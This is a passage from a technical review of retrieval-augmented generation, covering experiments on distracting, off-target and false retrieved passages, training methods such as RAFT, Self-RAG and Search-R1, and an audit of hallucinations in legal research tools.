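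On larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient, so declining all such questions would lose correct answers. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance, and for others the text provided one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore combined an automatic sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and withheld answers with a low combined score. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though in one case including the label made no difference.

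In Do and colleagues' tests, newer reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers than other models when retrieval failed, but they did not avoid them.

### True passages about something else

Insufficient text is especially misleading when it answers a slightly different question, as the K-45 page does for a customer with a K-40. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions, such as one about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. They wrote three short passages for each question:

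- a correct passage, with the 2015 figure;
- an off-target passage, which correctly gives the figure for 2016;
- a false passage, which gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015.

The options included "Insufficient information". The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without any passage.

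When given only the off-target passage, the models switched to its answer 29.3% of the time and declined to answer 12.2% of the time, although every passage stated its year, place or subject. One model, OLMo-2-13B, switched 72.8% of the time, and the other five averaged 20.6%. The switching rate also depended on the type of mismatch. The rate was 7.6% for one set of questions about places and 73.6% for questions about different people or things with the same name. The questions came from different sources, which may explain part of that gap, but the result is still a concern for shops with near-identical product names.

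Adding the correct passage reduced the switches to 0.9%. So with short, clearly labelled passages, off-target text was a problem mainly when the correct passage was missing.

In a separate test, the models recognised only 62.4% of the off-target passages as inapplicable. When a model had recognised one, it still chose that passage's answer 20.3% of the time. A relevance check before generation could remove some of these passages.

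Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only applicable passages and to decline to answer if there were none. When the prompt contained only an off-target passage, wrong switches fell to 15.1%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined 77.9% of the time. When the prompt contained only the correct passage, the instruction reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

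### Distractors beside the evidence

Distractors can cause errors even when the right passage is in the prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a passage is by giving it to the model alone, with an instruction to decline if it does not contain the answer. For a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, the score is

$$\text{distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{model declines} \mid q, p).$$

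A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer from the irrelevant passage.

The researchers then paired the right passage with a weak distractor (scoring below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) and tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on Natural Questions. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by about 6 to 11. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. The hard distractors had already misled the same model when it saw them alone, so an average irrelevant passage would lower accuracy less.

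In one example, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, while the distractor called the song's connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II* a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

The same passages tended to distract different models, so replacing the generator may reduce the number of errors without changing which pages cause them. The shop could use this overlap to find risky pages in advance, by scoring the K-45 page against questions about the K-40.

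### Why a better retriever can supply worse distractors

When a customer asks about returning a K-40, a weak retriever might find a page about returning a hired van because it contains the same verb. The generator can easily ignore that page. A stronger retriever filters it out, so the wrong pages that remain near the top, such as the K-45's return policy, match the question in subject, wording and type of answer. Their similarity to the right page can mislead the generator as well as the retriever.

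Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher the retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was on average. When they added a reranker, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, compared BM25 with e5, a stronger retriever based on embeddings. On Natural Questions, recall in the top 40 passages was 90% for e5 and 73% for BM25. As they added passages from e5 to the prompt, accuracy first rose and then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, it generally kept rising or fell only slightly.

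This difference does not prove that e5's distractors are worse. A strong retriever finds most of the evidence early, so later passages may add little except distractors, while a weaker one is still finding evidence it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every prompt contained one right passage and the rest were wrong. Wrong passages from e5 still did more harm than those from BM25 or random ones.

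Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages in this test but not with retrieved ones. Long-context tests that hide a fact among unrelated text can therefore make a model look more robust than it would be in a RAG system.

A strong retriever is still preferable because it finds the right page more often, but adding passages may stop helping sooner than with a weaker one. Guo and colleagues saw no decline with up to 40 Wikipedia passages, perhaps because they used models designed to work with retrieval.

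### The dispute over random passages

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported that adding random documents to retrieved ones could improve answers. With four retrieved documents, the gain was up to 7 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms. Random text from Reddit also helped, so the benefit did not depend on the extra documents coming from Wikipedia.

Leto and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral on ambiguous questions. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the quality of answers and citations at every level of similarity to the question. They found no clear relationship between similarity and how much quality fell, which fits poorly with the idea that similar passages distract most. Similarity to a question may be a poor measure of whether a passage contains a plausible wrong answer.

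Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original gains and traced most of them to the test's design. The original prompt instructed the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer. It also left out the chat format used by some of the models, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. These conditions caused many truncated answers and unnecessary refusals, especially when the prompt contained only the right passage.

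Llama 3 gave the most extreme result. Under the original conditions, it scored 14.6% with the right passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The low score came mostly from malformed output, often a row of underscores instead of an answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across five models, the random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt, they still raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points. Even so, developers have no good reason to pad prompts with random text, and an occasional unrelated page should do little harm.

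### The order of the passages

Models often make less use of text in the middle of a long prompt. Jin and colleagues took advantage of this by placing the highest-ranked passages at the two ends:

$$d_1, d_3, d_5, \ldots, d_6, d_4, d_2.$$

This made little difference with a few passages but consistently improved accuracy with many. It needs no training, but it helps only if the retriever ranks the useful passages above the distractors.

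In Mazuryk and colleagues' reproduction, the right passage was most useful next to the question, which came at the end of the prompt. With 18 distractors, Llama 2 scored 37.9% when the passage was next to the question, 23.6% when it was furthest away and 18.0% when it was in the middle. The restrictive output settings lowered all three scores.

Wang and colleagues put the question before the passages and found that the first passage had more influence. When a prompt contained a correct and a false passage, the models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct passage came first and 38.1% if the false one did. In both experiments, the passage nearest the question had more influence. Wang and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the passage in their experiment had more influence because it was near the question or because it came first. Developers should test passage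 order with the prompt layout their product will use.

### Leading models with web search

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer models on questions whose answers change over time. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. The researchers then diagnosed the errors of the two highest-scoring models:

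1. They checked whether the search had found all the necessary evidence.
2. They gave the model only that evidence. If it still failed, they classed the error as one of interpretation.
3. If it succeeded, they restored the other search results and supplied any missing evidence. If the model now failed, they classed the error as distraction.

An answer could have both a search error and a later one. The automatic diagnoses agreed closely with human checks.

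Most failures occurred after retrieval, and distraction by conflicting evidence was the main cause. The problem therefore persists in models far more capable than those in the earlier experiments, though the test does not measure how common it is in everyday use. The reported percentages imply only 144 questions and about 43 recorded errors for GPT-5.4, some of them due to outdated reference answers. Many questions also came from SealQA, whose writers revised each one until leading models consistently failed.

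Hu and colleagues also cite two more favourable results. In a 2026 paper by Zhang and others, reasoning models did as well with noisy text as with the evidence alone. The noise added by NoisyBench lowered performance on SealQA by only about 1%. These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' own if models have learned to ignore irrelevant text but still have trouble choosing between conflicting answers.

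The type of conflict matters too. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the distractors were older than the right document, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. That shortcut fails when a newer page answers a different question. If the shop updated the K-45 page last week and the K-40 page last year, a model might mistake the K-45's return period for a recent change to the K-40's. Hu and colleagues built a second benchmark that includes newer off-target pages and unreliable sources, and they report that tests with mostly outdated distractors make the task look much easier than it is.

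### False passages and correct memories

A false passage can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For each question, they took a document that contained the answer, changed that answer by varying amounts, and compared the model's response with the one it gave without the document.

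The table covers cases in which either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

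A model was less likely to follow a document when it had given its own answer a high probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate at which it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Models were also less likely to adopt implausible claims. When asked what year an American politician became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. It switched to 1965 when a document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053.

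Plausible errors are therefore the most dangerous. If a handbook gives a period of 30 days instead of the correct 45, a model is unlikely to reject the wrong figure, especially if it did not learn the right one in training.

More recent tests show that the problem remains. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B on 700 exam questions. They used a model to write a short reference article from each question and its answer, then versions with different kinds of error. Correct articles raised Llama's score from 42.3% without retrieval to 98.6%, while articles with factual errors lowered it to 27%.

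Across the benchmark, when articles contained false claims, models failed on 25–72% of the questions they had answered correctly with the correct articles. Articles that lacked useful information lowered accuracy much less. A model's accuracy without retrieval did not predict how well it would resist false claims, so developers cannot use an ordinary knowledge test to choose a robust generator.

These rates do not show whether models have improved since *ClashEval*. Yang and colleagues counted answers that the model had got right when given a correct article, whether or not it knew them from memory. In most of their tests, every article the retriever could return had the same kind of error, so the model had no correct version for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a false passage alone changed 75.4% of the answers that models had got right from memory. Adding the correct passage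 reduced this to 21.0%, averaged over both orders of the two passages. But their models were small and did not reason before answering.

### When to trust the retrieved text

If a model always follows its context, it repeats every error the retriever supplies, but if it relies on its training instead, it misses corrections. The shop could face this problem if it combines RAG with a model fine-tuned on a handbook that allows 45 days, and then changes the period to 30. The model should now answer from the retrieved page rather than from its training, but if the retriever finds the K-45 page by mistake, the model should answer from its training.

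A prompt can shift this balance. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4 followed documents more often when told to rely on them strictly than when told to use its judgement. Adding four related documents also changed how often models trusted the original one, but the effects differed:

- **GPT-4o:** It kept a correct memory against a wrong document 53.5% of the time, up from 35.5%. It accepted a correct document 86.8% of the time, down from 90.3%.
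- **Claude Opus:** It kept a correct memory 61.8% of the time, up from 60.8%. It accepted a correct document 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

Whether the extra documents help depends on how often the original document is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of these conflicts in which memory is right and the document is wrong. For GPT-4o, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$18.0\,e - 3.5\,(1-e),$$

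which is positive when $e$ is above about 0.16. For Claude Opus, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.92. The extra documents would therefore help GPT-4o even if the original document were right in most conflicts, but would help Claude Opus only if it were nearly always wrong.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between the two answers automatically by comparing the model's confidence with and without the document, after adjusting for its tendency to be more confident when it had one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on their test from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model followed wrong documents about two-thirds less often, but it kept a wrong answer from memory four times as often. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers do not offer.

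Better judgement can reduce both kinds of error. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted a correct document about equally often when it was the only one given, but Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often. The next section covers ways to train this judgement.

### Planted and natural errors

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the errors, so the failure rates they measured do not show how often a product would fail. Wu and colleagues warn that *ClashEval* contains far more errors than ordinary documents do. In *RAGStress*, Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the errors, and two of the five models tested are Claude models. Yang and colleagues note that the results may partly reflect Haiku's way of writing.

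Natural errors can be easier or harder to detect than those inserted by experimenters. An outdated handbook may carry an old date or disagree with a newer page, whereas an experimenter may change one number and leave no other clue. But Wang and colleagues' passages always stated the year, place or subject. A real passage may not name the product it describes, which would make an off-target answer harder to reject.

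Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, studied conflicts that arose without planted errors by asking seven models to answer questions once from memory and once using external tools. GPT-4o was right only when using tools on 7.2% of questions, and only when answering from memory on 2.7%. For QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. Always preferring the tool would have helped GPT-4o and harmed QwQ. These figures do not apply directly to retrieved documents, because many of the questions were mathematical and a model can also use a tool incorrectly. Neither warnings about misinformation nor additional retrieved text reliably resolved the conflicts.

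The shop could run a more relevant test with errors from its own files. It could replace the K-40 page with last year's version or with the current K-45 page, then add the correct page and repeat the questions with the two pages in each order. To estimate how many customers would receive a wrong answer, it would also need to check its search logs for how often the retriever makes each mistake.

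## Experiments that train the generator to handle retrieved text

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at using retrieved text, as Soudani and colleagues found with StableLM2, although Han and colleagues' trained models did gain from RAG. A more direct way to combine fine-tuning and retrieval is to put retrieved passages, including wrong ones, in the training prompts, so that the model practises the task it will face in use.

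### RAFT

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare this practice to studying for an open-book exam with the book at hand. Their recipe, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Take a question about the document collection, its answer and the document that supports the answer.
2. Add distractors. The main experiments used four.
3. For a share of the questions, leave out the right document and supply only distractors.
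4. Have a stronger model write out the reasoning, with word-for-word quotations from the right document, followed by the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce this text from the question and the documents.

For a question about returning a K-40, the training answer would quote the handbook's sentence about the K-40 and then give 45 days. The prompt would also contain the K-45 page, but the answer would include nothing from it.

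The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on medical questions (PubMed QA), HotpotQA and three sets of questions about programming libraries. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Untrained, with passages | Fine-tuned, no passages | Fine-tuned, with passages | RAFT, answers only | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed QA | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 0.03 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
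| HuggingFace | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

The ordinarily fine-tuned model became less accurate on four of the five tests when it was given passages, and RAFT avoided that loss. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, however, RAFT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning without passages, so the model may have answered those questions largely from memory. The untrained model scored 0.03% on HotpotQA mostly because its answers were in the wrong style, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 scored 41.5% on that test with passages and no special training.

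The "answers only" column shows results for training without the reasoning and quotations. On HotpotQA, most of the gain came from having passages in the training prompts, and the reasoning added 10 points. On HuggingFace, training without the reasoning did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while including it did much better. Zhang and colleagues think that a model trained on short answers alone overfits to them.

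They also varied the share of training questions that came with the right document. The best share was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Without the document, the model can produce the training answer only by memorising it, as the researchers intended. But every test prompt contained the right document, so the experiment didn't measure whether training on examples without it helps when retrieval fails.

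### Practice with irrelevant passages

RAFT needs a long written answer for every question. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues had already tried a less demanding method with Llama 2 13B in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023). For each training question, they supplied the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. They used at most 1,000 questions per dataset, and each training run took under four hours on one GPU.

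The table averages their scores on three datasets. ColBERTv2 is a retriever that the model did not encounter in training.

| Passages in training | Top Google result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | Top ColBERTv2 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Top result only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Mixture | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 56.6 |

Most of the benefit came from including any retrieved passages in training. The mixture clearly helped only when the model was given random passages, where it scored almost as high as a model that used no retrieval in training or when answering (48.7). Mazuryk and colleagues found that unrelated text does little harm to newer models under a sensible prompt, so the mixture's benefit with random passages is probably smaller today.

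### Grading the passages

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to decide when to search and to grade what came back. The model writes special tokens among its ordinary words to record four judgements:

- whether to search before the next sentence;
- whether a passage is relevant;
- whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all;
- how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5.

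GPT-4 wrote several thousand examples of each judgement, and the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate them. That model then added grades and passages to 150,000 training examples for the final model. When generating text, the final model drafts a separate continuation from each passage, and the system keeps the drafts with the best combination of probability and grades.

On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG scored 54.9%. Llama 2, trained on the same questions and answers without grades or passages, scored 48.7% when it received passages at test time. The two models differed most in their citations. On ASQA, 66.9% of Self-RAG's citations supported their claims, compared with 5.0% of Llama 2's, but Self-RAG's answers contained slightly fewer of the expected facts.

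Removing either the passages or the grades from training lowered performance substantially. Always using the top passage also hurt performance on PopQA and ASQA, which suggests that choosing among passages mattered. Giving more weight to the support grade improved citations but made the text less fluent.

Corrective RAG, or CRAG, uses a separate model to grade the retrieved passages. If they look poor, the system discards them and searches the web instead. This can help with general knowledge, but a web search about a shop's return period may find another shop's policy.

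A strict check on retrieved passages also rejects useful ones. Yoran and colleagues used a small model to check whether the passage implied the answer. If it did not, the system answered from memory. This protected the system from random passages, but with the top Google result it lowered the score on one set of multi-step questions from 56.0 to 39.9. The researchers examined cases where the check had rejected useful passages and found that it was wrong in about half of them.

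All these recipes date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that needed training just to give answers in the expected form. Their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the ablations still show what a model can learn from each kind of training.

### Agents that learn to search repeatedly

Supervised training requires example answers, which are hard to write or generate when they must include a whole series of searches. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model alternates between reasoning and searching. When it writes a query, the system adds three passages to the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in successful attempts, including the queries, more probable.

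The researchers excluded the retrieved passages from the training loss because the model did not write them. Including them lowered average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

Qwen2.5 7B was trained to search using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Compared with a single search by a model without this training, accuracy rose by an average of 13 points on those two datasets and 12.5 on five others. These results are good evidence that the training transfers to new questions, though all seven tests used the same retriever and the same copy of Wikipedia. Part of the gain may also come from learning to give the short answers that exact-match scoring requires. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise trained a model to search without giving it any examples of reasoning to copy.

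Later methods give credit for individual searches as well as for the final answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods with Search-R1's simple reward under equal conditions. The simple reward gave the highest average accuracy in three of five settings.

Training with the simple reward made the model slightly worse at writing queries. Given the same search history, its queries found 37.2% of the labelled documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model. Two of the other methods also lowered this figure, while one raised it by almost 10 points but led to fewer searches. An agent can therefore become more accurate by learning when to continue searching and how to use the results, even if each query gets slightly worse.

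### How a later search repairs or spreads an error

Suppose each search has a 0.80 chance of finding a fact. With two independent tries at one fact, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.20^2 = 0.96$. If the answer needs two facts and each gets one try, the chance of finding both is only 0.64, as in the earlier comparison of the K-40 and the K-45. If each fact gets two tries, the chance of finding both is $0.96^2$, or about 0.92.

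In one of Jin, Zeng and colleagues' examples, the model was asked where two national parks, Teide and Garajonay, are located. A search for both returned a page about Garajonay only. The model identified that Teide was missing, searched for it alone and correctly answered the Canary Islands.

A repair requires the model to notice the failure and to write a query that works better. If $s$ is the chance that the first search succeeds, $d$ the chance that the model notices a failure and $s'$ the chance that the new query succeeds, the chance of finding the fact is

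$$s + (1-s)\,d\,s'.$$

With $s = 0.80$, $d = 0.5$ and $s' = 0.4$, this gives 0.84 instead of 0.96. For two facts, it gives about 0.71.

In practice, retries are often far from independent. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of documents from each search that had already appeared in earlier searches. It was 4% with the simple reward and 40% with a method that rewarded every informative search. Allowing more searches than in training never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points, although most of their questions needed only a few searches.

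A mistake can also change what the agent looks for. In another of the *Search-R1* examples, the question asked who had directed a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played a sheriff in *Bonanza*:

1. The model correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal.
2. It searched for a film with both men and got a page about Cochran that did not settle the matter.
3. It repeated the query and got the same page.
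4. It then added "directed by Sam Peckinpah" to the query, although no passage had mentioned him.
5. The search returned a page about Peckinpah, and the model gave his name as the answer. The right answer was Louis King.

The last search correctly found the person named in its query, so a grader that checked only whether the page matched the query would have approved the page. Similarly, if a customer asks about the kettle that replaced the K-40 and the first search finds the wrong model, even a perfect second search will find the return period for the wrong kettle.

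Yoran and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a larger set of multi-step questions. With the top Google result at each step, 0.4% of runs failed to reach an answer within five steps. With random passages, 37% failed, usually because the model went into a loop. In the errors the researchers examined by hand, random passages mostly led the model to ask the wrong intermediate question, while low-ranked passages mostly led to a wrong intermediate answer.

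These trials show that bad passages can disrupt later steps as well as the final answer. They don't show how often this happens, because the *Search-R1* cases are selected examples and Yoran and colleagues supplied bad passages at every step. Measuring how far one retrieval error spreads would require planting a single wrong passage at a chosen step and comparing the later queries with those from a run without it.

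### Whether the training overfits

A model trained with one retriever may learn to handle only that retriever's mistakes. In a 2024 study of long prompts, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on passages from BM25, from e5 or from both, then tested it with those retrievers and two others. Training on the mixture worked best throughout. Training with BM25 alone transferred better to the new retriever that was more like BM25, and training with e5 alone to the one more like e5. The model therefore overfitted somewhat to its training retriever, and mixing retrievers reduced this.

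Search agents seem less sensitive. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained agents with three search engines and tested each agent with all three and Google. The table gives accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step questions.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with e5, approximate | Tested with e5, exact | Tested with Google |
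|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| e5, approximate | 24.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 52.8% |
| e5, exact | 31.2% | 40.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

For every engine used in training, an agent trained with a different one scored highest, whereas overfitting should have favoured the agent trained with that engine. These differences amount to only a few questions, but switching from BM25 to Google added at least 21 points for every agent, so the quality of the engine at test time mattered far more than whether it matched the one used in training.

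When the search engine returned random passages during training, the agent soon stopped searching. The researchers did not then give it a good engine, so it is unclear whether it would have started searching again.

Other agents have moved from a fixed collection to live search. *SAGE* (2026) trained agents on Wikipedia and tested them with Google. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, its training questions gave scores 36% to 50% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative training set. This shows that the skill carries over, but not how much accuracy the agents lost when the search engine changed. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on a saved copy of the web, which makes the results reproducible, and uses live search afterwards.

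Some developers also train the retriever. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training the agent and training the retriever on the agent's searches, which could make each depend on the other's particular behaviour. For ordinary RAG, joint training may not be worth that risk. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found about equal gains from training the retriever and generator separately or together.

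#### Gaps in the training collection

Zhao and colleagues found that missing documents did more damage than switching to a different collection. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked complete evidence in the widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model trained with the simple reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases, and got the full reward each time it did.

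Adding the missing documents to the training collection raised later accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. Removing the unanswerable questions instead left an accuracy gap of about a point or less between agents trained on the two collections. The missing documents therefore did harm because training rewarded answers without evidence. This is a practical counterpart to the bias that Lad and Hao attribute to badly retrieved training data.

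This seems to contradict RAFT's results, where including training examples without the document containing the answer appeared to help on some datasets. But RAFT is meant for a fixed collection whose answers are worth memorising, while a search agent has to learn to find documents for questions that were not in its training data.

#### New domains and different numbers of passages

Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT only on the collections it had trained on, so their results don't show how it would handle a new one. Yoran and colleagues did test new datasets. On one of these, Bamboogle, their mixture-trained model scored 64.7 with the top Google result, compared with 57.4 for the model trained without passages, so the training had taught the model to use passages. But the untrained model scored higher, at 68.0, with a few worked examples in its prompt.

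Varied training data also helps. With the total held at 50,000 examples, Jin and colleagues got better results on new tasks by training on a mixture of four datasets than on any one of them. *Harness-1* (June 2026), a search agent trained on only 4,352 different items, improved 2.2 times as much on the benchmarks furthest from its training data as on the others. Software outside the model tracks the candidate documents and the links between them, and the agent learns general operations such as rechecking a doubtful candidate. The larger gains may also partly reflect lower starting scores.

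The number of passages in training also matters. In RAFT's tests with three retrieved documents, the best training prompts contained four documents for Natural Questions, three for TriviaQA and two for HotpotQA. Training with only the right document gave poor results. Jin and colleagues found that training with 40 passages, the most that fitted, worked best regardless of how many passages were used at test time.

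Agents can also come to depend on a high search limit. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, two methods averaged about eight searches after training with a limit of 32, and they lost accuracy when the limit fell below eight. Accuracy usually peaked in the first half of the training run and then declined, so a developer needs held-out questions to decide when to stop.

### Learning to decline

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists acknowledging uncertainty among the skills that fine-tuning for RAG should teach. RAFT's missing-document examples train the model to do the opposite, since it has to give the full answer when nothing in the prompt supports it. Self-RAG partly addresses this by having the model grade its own sentences, so a developer can block any it marks as unsupported.

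Search-R1 gives a reward of 0 both for declining to answer and for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the reward. In one published example, the model searched three times to find which award a book had been a finalist for. It found only pages about the original article, then answered "National Magazine Award" when the correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

A penalty for wrong answers would change that incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

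$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 3$ it is 0.75. A shop that would rather send a customer to its staff than quote a wrong return period would choose a high $\lambda$.

For supervised training, the developer could keep RAFT's missing-document examples but replace each answer with a statement that the documents are not enough to answer the question. The developer would need to choose the share of these examples carefully, because a model trained on too many may decline to answer even when the relevant document is present. Wang and colleagues' instruction to decline if no passage applied also reduced accuracy somewhat when the correct passage was present.

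The shop can test a trained model by removing the K-40 page from the index and asking for the return period. If the model still answers 45 days, the answer comes from its training, and the model may keep giving it after the period changes.

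## Audits of deployed systems and classifications of their errors

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents, the retriever and often the errors. An audit puts questions to a finished product and grades the answers. It can give a better idea of how often users encounter errors, including ones that no experimenter thought to plant. But providers rarely reveal which passages reached the model, so auditors often can't tell whether the retriever or the generator failed.

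### Legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, the companies that run the main American legal databases launched research tools based on RAG, and in some of their marketing they promised answers or citations free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools with 202 questions. They registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick the ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes, 30 concerned simple facts about cases and 22 contained a false premise.

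The researchers graded every answer by hand for two kinds of error. An incorrect answer contains a false statement, while a misgrounded answer is true but cites a source that does not support it or does not apply. For example, it is correct to say that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges* is misgrounded.

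They counted both faults as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's and nearly half of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. Longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong, and one false statement was enough to count against the whole answer.

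All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But the researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates are not estimates for everyday legal work. The rates date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

### From a retrieved case to a false statement

One of Westlaw's errors shows how a real and relevant source can lead to a false answer:

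1. The tool cited *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 decision about the online game Second Life.
2. In the cited passage, the court described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. The company had said it would recognise players' full intellectual property rights in what they created.
3. The model wrote that the court had recognised those rights.

The search had found a suitable passage, but the generator presented one party's statement as a ruling. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would not have noticed the error, and even someone who skimmed the passage would have found almost the same words.

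In other cases, the search caused the error. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. This is the same kind of error as retrieving the K-45 page for a question about the K-40.

The cause of some errors was unclear. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines. The products listed the documents they retrieved, but not the excerpts the model received. The excerpt may not have shown that the case concerned tax, or the model may have ignored this detail.

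Magesh and colleagues used the lists of documents to identify likely causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. The columns can add up to more than 100% because an answer may have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
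| The source did not apply (wrong court, place or law, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

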